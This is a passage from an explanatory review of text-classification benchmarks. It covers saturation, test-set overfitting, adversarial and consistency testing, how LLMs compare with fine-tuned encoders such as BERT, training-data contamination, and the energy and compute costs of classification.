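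The models also had a weakness that the average didn't show. GLUE came with a diagnostic set that experts wrote to test particular features of language, such as double negation. On a correlation scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.42 on it and people scored 0.80.

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and asked other researchers to propose new ones. They received about 30 proposals and dropped tasks that were too easy for a BERT-based model or too hard for people without long training. The new benchmark did not stay difficult for long either. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives DeBERTa a score of 90.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with 89.8 for people, less than two years after the benchmark's release. Some of its test sets are very small. One has 146 items, so a single answer changes the score on that task by 0.7 points.

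Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, and found that only about half had results from three or more dates. They then grouped 1,079 curves of record scores by shape, each with at least five records over a year or more. The record rose steadily in 460 curves, rose quickly and then levelled off in 378, and stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump in 241.

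More than a fifth of the curves therefore had a plateau that later ended. Ott and colleagues list three possible causes of a plateau: methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or the benchmark has reached its ceiling. A flat curve alone does not show which cause is responsible. On Yelp polarity, the small gain from ULMFiT to BERT-large could have suggested a ceiling until XLNet came out.

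To compare benchmarks with different scoring rules, Ott and colleagues divide each improvement by the total rise from the first score to the latest record. Accuracy on AG News rose by 5.06 points from the character network to XLNet. VDCNN contributed 17% of that rise, DPCNN 36%, ULMFiT 37%, BERT-large 3% and XLNet 8%. These shares show how progress slowed, but not how far the scores are from the ceiling, because the scale ends at the latest record and a new record would shrink every share.

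### Using the same test set for years

Thousands of researchers have used the same few test sets, and each can see which earlier designs scored well. This reuse can raise scores without improving the models. Suppose a two-class test set has 1,000 items with hidden labels, and a website returns the score of every submission. Someone submits 101 sets of random answers, each of which scores 50%, give or take 1.6 points. They then reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 101. The vote scores about 60% on this test set but is right only half the time on new texts. With 25,000 items, the size of IMDb's test set, the same trick gives only about 52%.

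*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) warned about this kind of overfitting and cited Kaggle's data-analysis competitions as evidence. In these competitions, a public leaderboard shows scores on one test set, and a second, private set decides the final result. The paper reports that comparing scores on the two sets often revealed significant overfitting to the public one.

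Later evidence is more reassuring. A study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions found little overfitting of this kind, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). Public rankings also predicted private ones well, which left the researchers "deeply surprised", according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' order stayed nearly the same. A change in the kind of images explains most of the drop.

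Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of deliberately using the test set to choose hyperparameters. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three GLUE tasks: RTE, MRPC and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In each run, they tried 30 random settings and compared the one that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set.

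Tuning models on the test set raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the GLUE tasks and by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. In 35 of 40 cases, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. When only one model was tuned this way, it moved past a competitor in 18 of the 40 cases, compared with two when all the models were tuned.

A published gain is therefore most doubtful when the new model was tuned on the test set and the older one was not. The same problem can affect GLUE's development sets, which many papers report scores on because the test labels are private. For example, Fregonara and colleagues say that RoBERTa's code keeps the version with the best validation accuracy and reports its accuracy on the same data.

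The experiment tried only thirty random settings, whereas researchers have spent years building on each other's successes, so it may understate the total effect. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder with many classes, which suggests that two-class tests such as SST-2 and IMDb are more prone to it than Ohsumed, which has 23.

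### What a high average can hide

A model can score well on average and still fail on particular kinds of text. Some researchers look for such failures by making a small change to a test item that reverses its label. For example, changing "a gripping film" to "a film that tries to be gripping" turns praise into criticism while keeping most of the words. Others make changes that should not affect the label, and some text classifiers have changed their answer when a single character changed.

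Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built Dynabench, a website where people write texts to fool a current model. Other people check that the intended label is right, and researchers use the texts to test models and train stronger ones, which become the targets of the next round. Kiela and colleagues dispute the common view that sentiment classification is solved. For their sentiment test, some workers wrote misleading sentences from scratch and others edited a sentence from a real review. Editing worked better because it gave more varied sentences.

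The clearest results come from natural language inference, where models with over 90% accuracy on two standard benchmarks scored below 50% on the later rounds of texts written to fool them. These scores don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because people kept only texts that a strong model got wrong. How often people fool the model is a fairer measure, and in the later rounds crowd workers succeeded in fewer than one attempt in ten.

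Repeating a test can also reveal differences that a single try hides. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four similar questions, and each model answered every question six times. A question's consistency score is the probability that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct, so a single wrong answer lowers it from 1 to one third. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores.

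The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average consistency score was 86%. Some drop is inevitable because a family score requires 16 correct answers. If each answer were independently right 97% of the time, the score would be 61%. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions.

The stricter score, consistency, also separated the models better. The first and fifth models in the ranking, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 97.8% and 95.6% on a single try. That 2.2-point gap is slightly smaller than their combined margin of error of about 2.3 points, so single-try scores do not reliably separate them. On consistency they scored 92.4% and 80.5%, a gap of 11.9 points, which is well above the combined margin of 7.7. A benchmark that looks saturated under one scoring rule can therefore still be used to rank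 models under another.

These results provide little direct evidence about text classification. More than half of the questions include an image, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of simple questions.

### When saturation means the task is solved

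Saturation can also mean that the best models have mastered a skill, if the benchmark tests that skill well and their scores are all near its ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation a problem only when scores converge for another reason, such as a test set too small to detect real differences.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become consistent on a task as they master it. They tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets and presented every example in 24 ways, with variations that included rewording the prompt, changing the examples in it and adding random characters. On IMDb, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer all 24 times for 81% to 94% of the reviews. On harder datasets they were much less consistent, and accuracy explained 92% of the variation in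 consistency.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models are already reliable enough to use on older tasks such as IMDb. They note that if errors were spread at random over the 24 versions, consistency on IMDb would be only 33% to 54%. That is a weak comparison, because a model that always misjudged the same 4% of reviews would be perfectly consistent, and some reviews are bound to be hard in every version because they are ambiguous. Even the best model changed its answer at least once on 6% of the reviews. The prompt changes were also mild and were not meant to fool the models.

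A saturated benchmark can still show that a model is weak. R8 can no longer rank the best Transformers, since DeBERTa classifies only six more of its 2,189 test articles correctly than BERT-base does. But Text GCN made about 76 more errors on R8 than an SVM trained on single words, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

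## Do large language models do better on these tasks?

Large language models (LLMs) often match or beat fine-tuned encoders such as BERT at classifying sentiment, even without labelled examples. For topics and other categories, a small encoder trained on thousands of labelled texts usually does as well or better.

### Three ways to use an LLM as a classifier

The simplest way to classify text with a large language model is to give it an instruction that names the possible labels, followed by the text. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. Few-shot classification adds some labelled examples to the prompt. The model's parameters stay the same, so the examples affect only that answer. Fine-tuning, as with BERT, changes the parameters.

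Updating billions of parameters takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. Where a layer would multiply its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, it now computes:

*Wx* + (α/*r*)*BAx*

*A* reduces the input to *r* numbers, *B* expands the result to the original length, and α is a scaling constant. A matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. With *r* = 32, *A* and *B* together have 262,144, which is 1/64 as many. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, trained 84 million of the 8.1 billion parameters in Llama 3 8B this way. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters.

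A fine-tuned encoder gives a probability for each class, so its answer is always a valid label. An LLM writes its answer as text, which may not match any of the labels. In *Text Classification via Large Language Models*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 whether the review sentence "press the delete key" was positive or negative, and it answered "neutral". The benchmark's label is negative.

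### GPT-3 in 2023

The GPT-3 study tested several ways of prompting the 175-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy in percent, with BERT-base scores from Galke and colleagues. Each GPT-3 row after the first adds one change to the row above.

| Method | R8 (news topics) | MR (film sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 98.03 | 86.61 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 97.76 | 91.16 |
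| GPT-3, instruction only | 90.19 | 88.69 |
| GPT-3, 16 random examples | 91.58 | 89.15 |
| + prompt for clues and reasoning | 97.60 | 90.03 |
| + examples chosen by RoBERTa | 98.29 | 91.90 |
| + vote over several answers | 98.78 | 92.39 |

GPT-3, given only an instruction, beat BERT-base on MR, the dataset where training on outside text had helped most in earlier comparisons. On R8, it scored nearly eight points lower than BERT-base.

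The reasoning prompt asks GPT-3 to list clues such as keywords and tone, then reason from them before choosing a label. GPT-3 also wrote the clues and reasoning for the example texts, after seeing their correct labels. On R8 this prompt accounts for most of the gain in the table, but its exact effect is uncertain because the same method scores 93.29% in a second table, which covers part of the test set.

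Sun and colleagues chose examples for GPT-3 by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on the whole training set and using it to find the 16 training texts most similar to each test text. The best GPT-3 system therefore relied on all the labelled data and on a fine-tuned encoder. It correctly classified about 22 more R8 articles and about 44 more MR sentences than RoBERTa-large alone.

Galke and colleagues describe the setup as 16 examples per class, but the original paper describes it as 16 per prompt. R52 has 52 classes, so 16 per class would put 832 news stories in each prompt, which would far exceed GPT-3's limit of 4,096 tokens.

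The study also reports that GPT-3, with 16 labelled examples per class to draw on, matched RoBERTa trained on 1,024 per class. That comparison is doubtful. With 16 examples per class, RoBERTa scored 21.87% on AG News, below the 25% expected from guessing, and even with 1,024 it reached only 78.09%. This suggests the researchers trained it poorly on small samples. The sample sizes are also questionable, because 1,024 articles for each of R8's eight classes would total 8,192, but R8's training set has only 5,485.

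### The classic datasets in 2026

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, February 2026) compared two LLMs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The scores are macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) in percent, which is almost the same as accuracy on these balanced datasets.

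| Dataset | Best encoder | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o, few-shot | Claude, zero-shot | Claude, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.84 | 96.11 | 96.16 | 96.45 | 96.48 |
| SST-2 | 94.42 | 87.00 | 90.45 | 91.78 | 94.41 |
| AG News | 94.63 | 87.93 | 89.65 | 91.35 | 90.56 |

On DBpedia the best encoder scored 99.40 and the best LLM 98.83. Claude's lead on IMDb was about 205 of 12,500 reviews, too many to be due to chance. However, the encoders scored lower on IMDb than encoders had in earlier work. BERT scored 93.4%, while the 2019 study of BERT fine-tuning reported 94.6% for the base model, and XLNet reached 96.8% that year.

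The SST-2 split may have favoured the encoders. Valdes Gonzalez used 47,144 training texts and 10,103 test texts, each more than five times the number in the usual version. The larger set includes phrases cut from the sentences, so parts of the same sentence may be in both the training and test data.

In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (September 2026), Sada, Mishin and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer and larger LLMs. Their simplest model was Naive Bayes, which estimates from word counts how likely each class is and treats the words as independent evidence. The trained models had about 10,000 labelled texts per dataset. For 20 Newsgroups, they removed message headers and footers, which makes the task harder than in earlier papers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

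| Model | Amazon polarity | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, trained | 88.2 | 89.1 | 71.2 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 93.5 | 90.6 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.2 | 93.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, zero-shot | 97.8 | 89.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 5 examples | 98.0 | 88.4 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, zero-shot | 98.0 | 84.8 | 66.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (744B), zero-shot | 98.0 | 88.2 | 72.6 |

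On Amazon polarity, LLMs given no labelled examples were more accurate than fastText, which scored 94.6% after training on all 3.6 million reviews. On the two topic datasets, a fine-tuned LLM with 8 billion parameters did best, ahead of zero-shot models up to 90 times its size.

The tie between Naive Bayes and the 27-billion-parameter model on AG News is less certain than it looks. Naive Bayes labelled 2,000 test articles but the LLM labelled only 500, so the LLM's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. In a later experiment that combined the two models, apparently on the smaller sample, Naive Bayes scored 85.6% and the LLM 88.8%. The paper's paired test (*p* = 0.07) is also consistent with a gap of that size, but not with one of 0.1 points.

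The next table sets the highest LLM scores in these comparisons beside the best earlier results.

| Dataset | Best earlier score (%) | Highest LLM score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.55 (XLNet, 2019) | 96.40 (GPT-3 with RoBERTa, 2023) |
| SST-2 | 97.2 (best on GLUE, May 2020) | 97.39 (GPT-3 with RoBERTa, 2023) |
| IMDb | 96.80 (XLNet, 2019) | 96.48 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, February 2026) |
| DBpedia | 99.40 (XLNet, 2019) | 98.83 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, February 2026) |

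The 2026 scores come from different test splits, so small differences between the columns mean little. The lead on SST-2 amounts to about three sentences. Only the 0.85-point lead on AG News is large enough to be significant in an unpaired test. None of these comparisons includes a proprietary LLM released in 2026, so the newest models might score higher. But there is little room for improvement on IMDb, where Claude disagreed with 3.5% of the labels and Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 2.9% are faulty.

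### Newer and less familiar tasks

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models on six harder two-class tasks in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*. Three involve detecting hate speech in Chinese posts, either in their original form, with words replaced by emoji, or with words replaced by others that sound alike. The other three involve detecting malicious code, false statements, and legal text in source code.

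They tested four fine-tuned encoders, zero-shot prompting, and a method that trains a small classifier on an LLM's hidden states (the vectors inside the network) without changing the LLM. The LLMs had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Best encoder | Classifier on LLM's hidden states | LLM, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89.6 | 83.2 | 72.8 |
| Hate speech, emoji | 85.4 | 79.0 | 69.1 |
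| Hate speech, sound-alikes | 84.5 | 75.5 | 68.6 |
| Legal text | 96.0 | 92.3 | 80.3 |
| Malicious code | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.1 |
| False statements | 75.7 | 89.3 | 85.7 |

Encoders matched or beat LLMs on five of the six tasks. On the original hate-speech posts, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 79.6, better than the smaller LLMs but well below the best encoder's 89.4. The replaced words in the hate-speech posts follow regular patterns, which an encoder can learn from labelled examples. Detecting false statements requires facts about the world, and LLMs are trained on far more of these than an ordinary training set can contain. The comparison's main weakness is that it left out fine-tuned LLMs.

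*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, November 2025) compares nine zero-shot LLMs with fine-tuned versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. The models classified parliamentary speeches by sentiment (three labels) and topic (22), web texts by genre (eight), and news articles by topic (17).

On sentiment, most LLMs matched or beat the encoder, which was trained on about 13,000 labelled sentences. On genre and topic, the encoder beat most LLMs. Across all the test sets, the average rank was 2.29 for GPT-5, 2.36 for GPT-4o and 3.21 for the encoders, where 1 is best. The strongest LLMs were slightly ahead overall, and GPT-5 did little better than GPT-4o, which came out about a year earlier.

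The genre result for South Slavic languages is weak evidence for encoders. The researchers had removed difficult texts from those test sets, which have only 80 texts each. Each LLM also ran only once on each dataset.

Kanatov and colleagues' October 2026 comparison tested every model on the same 2,000 bug reports about Eclipse, a programming tool. The models had to predict whether the reporter had marked each bug as critical, major, minor or trivial. CodeBERT is an encoder pre-trained on code and text.

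| Model | Macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 30.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, zero-shot | 32.1 |
| Best TF-IDF classifier | 48.9 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 48.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 52.6 |

Fine-tuned Llama 3 correctly classified 336 reports that CodeBERT got wrong, and CodeBERT correctly classified 318 that Llama got wrong, a difference that is not statistically significant. However, Llama found only 36% of the critical reports, while CodeBERT found 47%.

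This test set has bug reports spread evenly over the four classes, but real reports are not. Kanatov and colleagues estimated the scores for a realistic mix, with many major bugs and few trivial ones. Llama led by 5.5 points in that estimate, which assumes each model's behaviour on each class stays the same.

The gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned LLMs probably overstates the value of fine-tuning. The zero-shot models used different versions of the weights and different software from the fine-tuned ones, and the scoring program counted any answer without a recognisable label as "minor". About two thirds of the reports were labelled "minor" in the zero-shot results, either from the model's answer or by default.

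### What decides the outcome

The number of labelled examples matters most. Naive Bayes needed about 10,000 to catch up with the zero-shot 27-billion-parameter model on 20 Newsgroups and to come close on AG News. On Amazon polarity, 10,000 were not enough. DistilBERT outperformed Naive Bayes from about 250 examples onward on AG News and Amazon polarity, but never on 20 Newsgroups.

Without labeled training data, an encoder can be an alternative to an LLM. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models on 22 English datasets with no task-specific training. Some were encoders trained on natural language inference, which score whether a text supports a sentence such as "the sentiment of this review is positive". The best of these had an average macro F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.67 for the best LLM, which had 12 billion parameters. A reranker with 8 billion parameters did better than both, averaging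 0.72. Rerankers are trained to judge how well a document answers a search query, and this one was given the text as the query and the label descriptions as documents.

The same tests show diminishing returns from size within one family of LLMs. Qwen3 averaged 0.65 with 4 billion parameters and 0.66 with 8 billion. For much larger models, the Amazon scores reported by Sada and colleagues were flat, between 97.4% and 98.0% from 27 billion parameters to a trillion.

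Trained models have an advantage when a label's meaning is specific to the people who assign it. Most people agree on what a positive review is, so an LLM needs no explanation. But the line between "major" and "minor" bugs depends on the habits of the people who file them, and a short definition in the prompt does not describe those habits. The GPT-3 study shows how strongly an LLM relies on the ordinary meaning of labels. When Sun and colleagues swapped the labels on SST-2, so that "negative" stood for positive reviews, accuracy fell from about 97% to 65%, even with examples in the prompt. Meaningless labels such as "Cf" and "Ng" lowered it only to 95%.

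Examples in the prompt can convey some of a dataset's conventions, but they don't always raise scores. Adding them raised GPT-4o's score by 3.5 points on SST-2 and 1.7 on AG News, but lowered Claude's by 0.8 on AG News.

Language made less difference than one might expect. LLMs scored 2 to 7 points lower in South Slavic languages than in English on parliamentary sentiment, and 3 to 10 points lower on parliamentary topics. LLaMA 3.3 officially supports eight languages, none of them South Slavic, but its gaps on the two tasks were only 5 and 7 points. The encoders still ranked better in South Slavic languages (2.82) than in English (4.67), where GPT-5 and GPT-4o were both clearly ahead of them.

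No study varied text length alone, so its effect is hard to isolate. LLMs did better on IMDb than on short SST-2 texts, and 13% of IMDb reviews are too long for BERT. But on bug reports, CodeBERT also had to truncate 13% of the texts and still tied with Llama, which could process much more of each text. XLNet, which can process long reviews, had already matched Claude's IMDb score in 2019.

### Were the test sets in the training data?

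LLMs learn from huge amounts of web text, and copies of the classic datasets have been online for years, so a model's training data may include the test texts with their labels. This is especially likely for sentiment data, because a review on its original site usually appears next to the star rating that produced the label.

Researchers who know the training data can measure the effect of overlap directly. In the bug-report study, 159 test reports also appeared in the training set. XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, was right on 87% of these copies and 44% of the other reports. The figures were 68% and 50% for CodeBERT, and 56% and 52% for fine-tuned Llama 3. Most LLM developers do not publish their pre-training data, so outsiders cannot make this comparison for IMDb or AG News. Aarab left out models whose documentation lists the test datasets as labelled training data, but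 warns that undocumented overlap may remain.

A calculation shows how much memorisation it would take to explain an LLM's lead. Suppose a model remembers the labels of a share *c* of the test texts and has accuracy *a* on the rest. Its measured accuracy is then:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

On Amazon polarity, an LLM scored 98.0% and DistilBERT 93.5%. If the LLM were no better than DistilBERT on unseen reviews, it would need to have memorized 69% of the test set to score that high. On IMDb, where Claude led RoBERTa by only 1.64 points, memorizing 32% would be enough to explain the lead. Small leads are therefore much easier to explain by contamination than large ones.

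Sada and colleagues checked for contamination by running the same models on a less well-known dataset of financial news tweets labelled bearish, bullish or neutral. Naive Bayes, trained on labelled tweets, scored 81.7%, compared with 73.0% for the 27-billion-parameter LLM and 63.6% for the 397-billion-parameter one. They suggest that the Amazon result may therefore partly reflect memorisation. But the tweets also differ in subject and in how their labels were defined, and the dataset is also public, so the drop may have nothing to do with memorisation.

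The AG News scores are evidence that LLMs have not heavily memorised that dataset's labels. The dataset has been public since 2015, yet zero-shot LLMs scored only 83% to 91% on it, below a fine-tuned encoder. A model that had memorised the labels would have scored much higher.

A more reliable safeguard is to keep the test data private. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues did so for their genre and topic tests but not for sentiment, whose test set is public. The LLMs also did best relative to the encoders on sentiment. Familiarity with the test data could have helped them, but so could the labels, since sentiment needs less explanation than 22 policy topics.

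## Is a small gain worth the cost of a bigger or more complex model?

A small gain is worth paying for when the errors it avoids would cost more than the extra computing. Developing a model is a one-time expense, but running it costs money for every text, so the answer can differ between a company that classifies a billion messages a year and a researcher who sorts a thousand abstracts once.

### The cost of developing a model

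The best-known early figures come from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They measured how much power several models drew during training and multiplied it by the training times in the original papers:

energy in kWh = 1.58 × hours × watts / 1,000

To train BERT-base, 64 GPUs drew about 12,000 watts for 79 hours. Multiplying that energy by 1.58, to cover cooling and other overhead in an average data centre of 2018, gives roughly 1,500 kWh. At the average US mix of power sources, that emitted about 650 kg of carbon dioxide, which Strubell and colleagues compare to a flight across the United States. Renting the GPUs would have cost between $3,751 and $12,571.

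The final training run is often a small part of a project's computing cost. Strubell and colleagues also examined the logs of one of their own projects, a model that analyses sentence structure. One training run cost at most $175 in rented computing. Over 172 days, the project used 4,789 runs, which added up to 27 years of GPU time, about 2,000 times that of a single run. The total cost was between $103,000 and $350,000.

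Strubell and colleagues' most quoted example is an automated search for a better Transformer design, which raised a translation score by 0.1 points, to 29.7, at a cost of at least $150,000. They estimated that the same search on GPUs would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars in their lifetimes. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson and colleagues at Google, where the search had run, put the real figure at 3.2 tonnes, because the search had trained much smaller models than the estimate assumed and had used more efficient hardware. The search produced the Evolved Transformer, which outperformed the ordinary Transformer only at small sizes in later tests.

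The prices are out of date too. Portes and colleagues (2023), in *MosaicBERT*, trained a model of BERT-base's quality from scratch for about $20.

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, put the costs into one formula:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

The computation needed to produce a result grows with the computation per example, the size of the training dataset and the number of experiments with different settings. These multiply, so a model that takes twice as long per text, trains on ten times the data and is tried with five times as many settings needs 100 times as much computation. XLNet, for example, was trained on much more text than BERT-large and needed at least five times as much chip time, and it made about 31 fewer errors on the 7,600 test articles of AG News.

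The formula leaves out the number of passes through the data, and different settings can change the cost per example. *HyperMixer* (2022), which proposes a cheaper alternative to the Transformer, reports the three factors separately because a single total is ambiguous. A company that runs a finished model on millions of texts cares mostly about E, while a laboratory that trains hundreds of variants cares about all three.

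Schwartz and colleagues called work on models that need a lot of computation valuable, but objected that it crowded out other research. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, 90% of those from the language-processing conference ACL aimed for higher accuracy, and only 10% argued for a gain in efficiency. They proposed that papers report the number of arithmetic operations behind each result. This number doesn't depend on the hardware, and it measures the computation done better than the number of parameters does. For example, fastText has 100 million parameters, each rarely used.

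They also reported that the computation used for record-setting models grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Growth has continued, though more slowly. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that computation across all notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year on average since 2010.

### The cost of classifying one text

*Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (Zschache and Hartwig, 2025) measures the energy that trained models use to classify text. Its main dataset contains public comments on where to store nuclear waste, in 14 categories. It also uses four public datasets, with ten random samples drawn from each, and 200 texts for training and 200 for testing in each sample.

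The best simple model was a linear classifier on embeddings. A pre-trained encoder turns each text into 768 numbers, and the classifier learns from those. The LLMs received only an instruction, with no examples. The table compares the linear classifier with the most accurate LLM that answers without writing out its reasoning. Where several LLMs tied, it shows the one that used the least energy. The last column gives the extra energy used per error avoided.

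| Dataset | Linear classifier: accuracy | Energy (Wh) | Best LLM: accuracy | Energy (Wh) | Extra Wh per avoided error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 83% | 0.0021 | 88% | 34.15 | 3.4 |
| Yelp Full | 43% | 0.04 | 68% | 38.20 | 0.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | 79% | 0.01 | 91% | 8.37 | 0.3 |
| Emotion (six classes) | 59% | under 0.01 | 60% | 8.82 | 4.4 |
| Nuclear waste comments | 57% | 0.12 | 51% | 48.66 | none avoided |

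On AG News, the LLM used about 16,000 times as much energy as the linear classifier to gain five points. On the German comments on nuclear waste, it used 400 times as much and did worse. These ratios are rough, because the measuring software recorded power only every 15 seconds and the linear classifier finished the German comments in under two seconds. The linear classifier's measured energy use was 57 times higher on 189 German comments than on 200 news items, which text length alone is unlikely to explain. Even so, the smallest ratio is in the hundreds.

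The accuracy gap on AG News depends on how much training data the linear classifier had. With 200 labelled texts, it scored 83%. fastText, trained on all 120,000, scored 92.5%, more than the LLM. On Yelp Full, the LLM's 68% was above fastText's 63.9% but below the 73% that XLNet reached in 2019.

A fine-tuned BERT-base should use about as much energy per text as the linear classifier in the table, or less. Zschache and Hartwig did not test one, but the encoder behind their linear classifier processes text in much the same way and is larger, with 278 million parameters to BERT-base's 110 million.

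Models that reason before answering used far more energy than ordinary LLMs and were not always more accurate. On AG News, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model used 14 times as much energy as an ordinary LLM of the same size and was less accurate, at 83% against 88%. At 8 billion parameters, reasoning also used 14 times as much energy but raised accuracy from 71% to 82%. Energy use also depended on hardware. When the answer was a single label, older GPUs used about half as much energy as the newest ones, and splitting the largest model across two machines nearly doubled its energy use.

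The electricity cost is small in absolute terms. Classifying a million news items with the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 170 kWh, or roughly $20 at the 12 cents per kWh that Strubell and colleagues used. The hardware costs much more. On the German comments, the model occupied two GPUs for 0.86 seconds per text, which comes to about $950 per million texts if a GPU rents for $2 an hour. A server that handled many texts at once would lower this cost.

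### How error falls as computation grows

In many experiments, error follows a power law in the amount of computation C:

error = floor + a · C^(−β)

The floor is the error that more computation can't remove, because some labels are wrong and some texts are ambiguous. The constant *a* sets the scale of the rest of the error, and β sets how fast it shrinks as C grows. Halving the error above the floor requires multiplying C by 2^(1/β), which is 2⁵, or 32, if β is 0.2. In the next table, the error starts eight points above the floor.

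| Computation | Error above the floor (points) | Gain from this step (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 8 | – |
| 32× | 4 | 4 |
| 1,024× | 2 | 2 |
| 32,768× | 1 | 1 |

Each step takes 32 times as much computation as the one before and reduces error by half as much. But every doubling of computation removes 13% of the remaining avoidable error, however low that error already is. Developers can therefore train several small models, estimate β, and predict how well a large one will perform before training it.

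Thompson and colleagues used the same kind of relationship as a warning in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). In statistical theory, error falls with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times the data. Deep networks work best with more parameters than examples, so the network has to grow fourfold as well. Four times the examples, each needing four times the work, takes 16 times the computation, or β = 0.25. But the actual computation used in image recognition had grown with about the ninth power of the improvement, and at that rate halving the error takes around 500 times as much.

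Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that ten times the computation lowers a language model's loss on next-word prediction by about 11% (a power law with an exponent of about 0.05). Loss depends on the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next, so this rate doesn't carry over directly to classification errors.

### Why tiny gains can go with large ones

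The same increase in computation can bring a tiny gain on one benchmark and a large gain on another. Suppose a model's error on IMDb is 3.5%, of which 2.9 points come from faulty labels. With β = 0.2, a 32-fold increase in computation would remove half of the remaining 0.6 points, or about 75 errors on the 25,000 test reviews. On a task where the error starts 40 points above the floor, the same increase would remove 20 points. XLNet's components showed a similar pattern with no change in model size. They added about five points on the reading test SQuAD and almost nothing on SST-2.

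Konuk and Smith (2019), in *An empirical study of the relation between network architecture and complexity*, tested the idea on photographs by training networks of several depths and widths on tasks with up to 3,761 classes. Larger networks were more accurate at every number of classes, with diminishing returns, but tasks with more classes gained more from size in absolute terms. The study's plan was peer-reviewed before the experiments began, but they ran out of time to complete some repetitions and to test more than one family of networks.

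A saturated text-classification benchmark is therefore useful for judging whether someone who only wants to classify film reviews needs a larger model, but it gives little evidence about whether that model is better in general.

Many tasks can also share the compute used to pre-train a large model. RoBERTa took around 25,000 GPU-hours to train, so if a thousand groups fine-tune it, each group's share is 25 GPU-hours. Zschache and Hartwig left training energy out of their comparison partly because nobody knows how many users of a public model to divide it among. The argument is weaker for a design that helps with only one dataset, because the whole development effort goes toward a single result.

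### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Rich Sutton's influential essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that seventy years of AI research have repeatedly favoured search and learning, general methods that can use more computation, over methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. In Sutton's account, researchers who built in such knowledge made quick progress, then got stuck, and others overtook them with simpler methods and faster computers. His examples include chess, where deep search beat programs that relied on an understanding of the game, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat rules about words and the vocal tract.

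Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people designed convolutional networks, one of machine learning's great successes, using the knowledge that an object stays the same when it moves across an image. He thought human ingenuity had moved into designing networks and collecting data. He also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate, and pointed to the energy it uses.

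The history of text classification gives each view some support. Pre-training on outside text, a general method that can use more data and computing, brought larger gains than most hand-designed additions such as sentence-level attention or word graphs, which fits Sutton's argument. But attention inside the Transformer is also a human design, and it has lasted. RoBERTa owes much of its advantage over BERT to better training settings, which people found by experiment.

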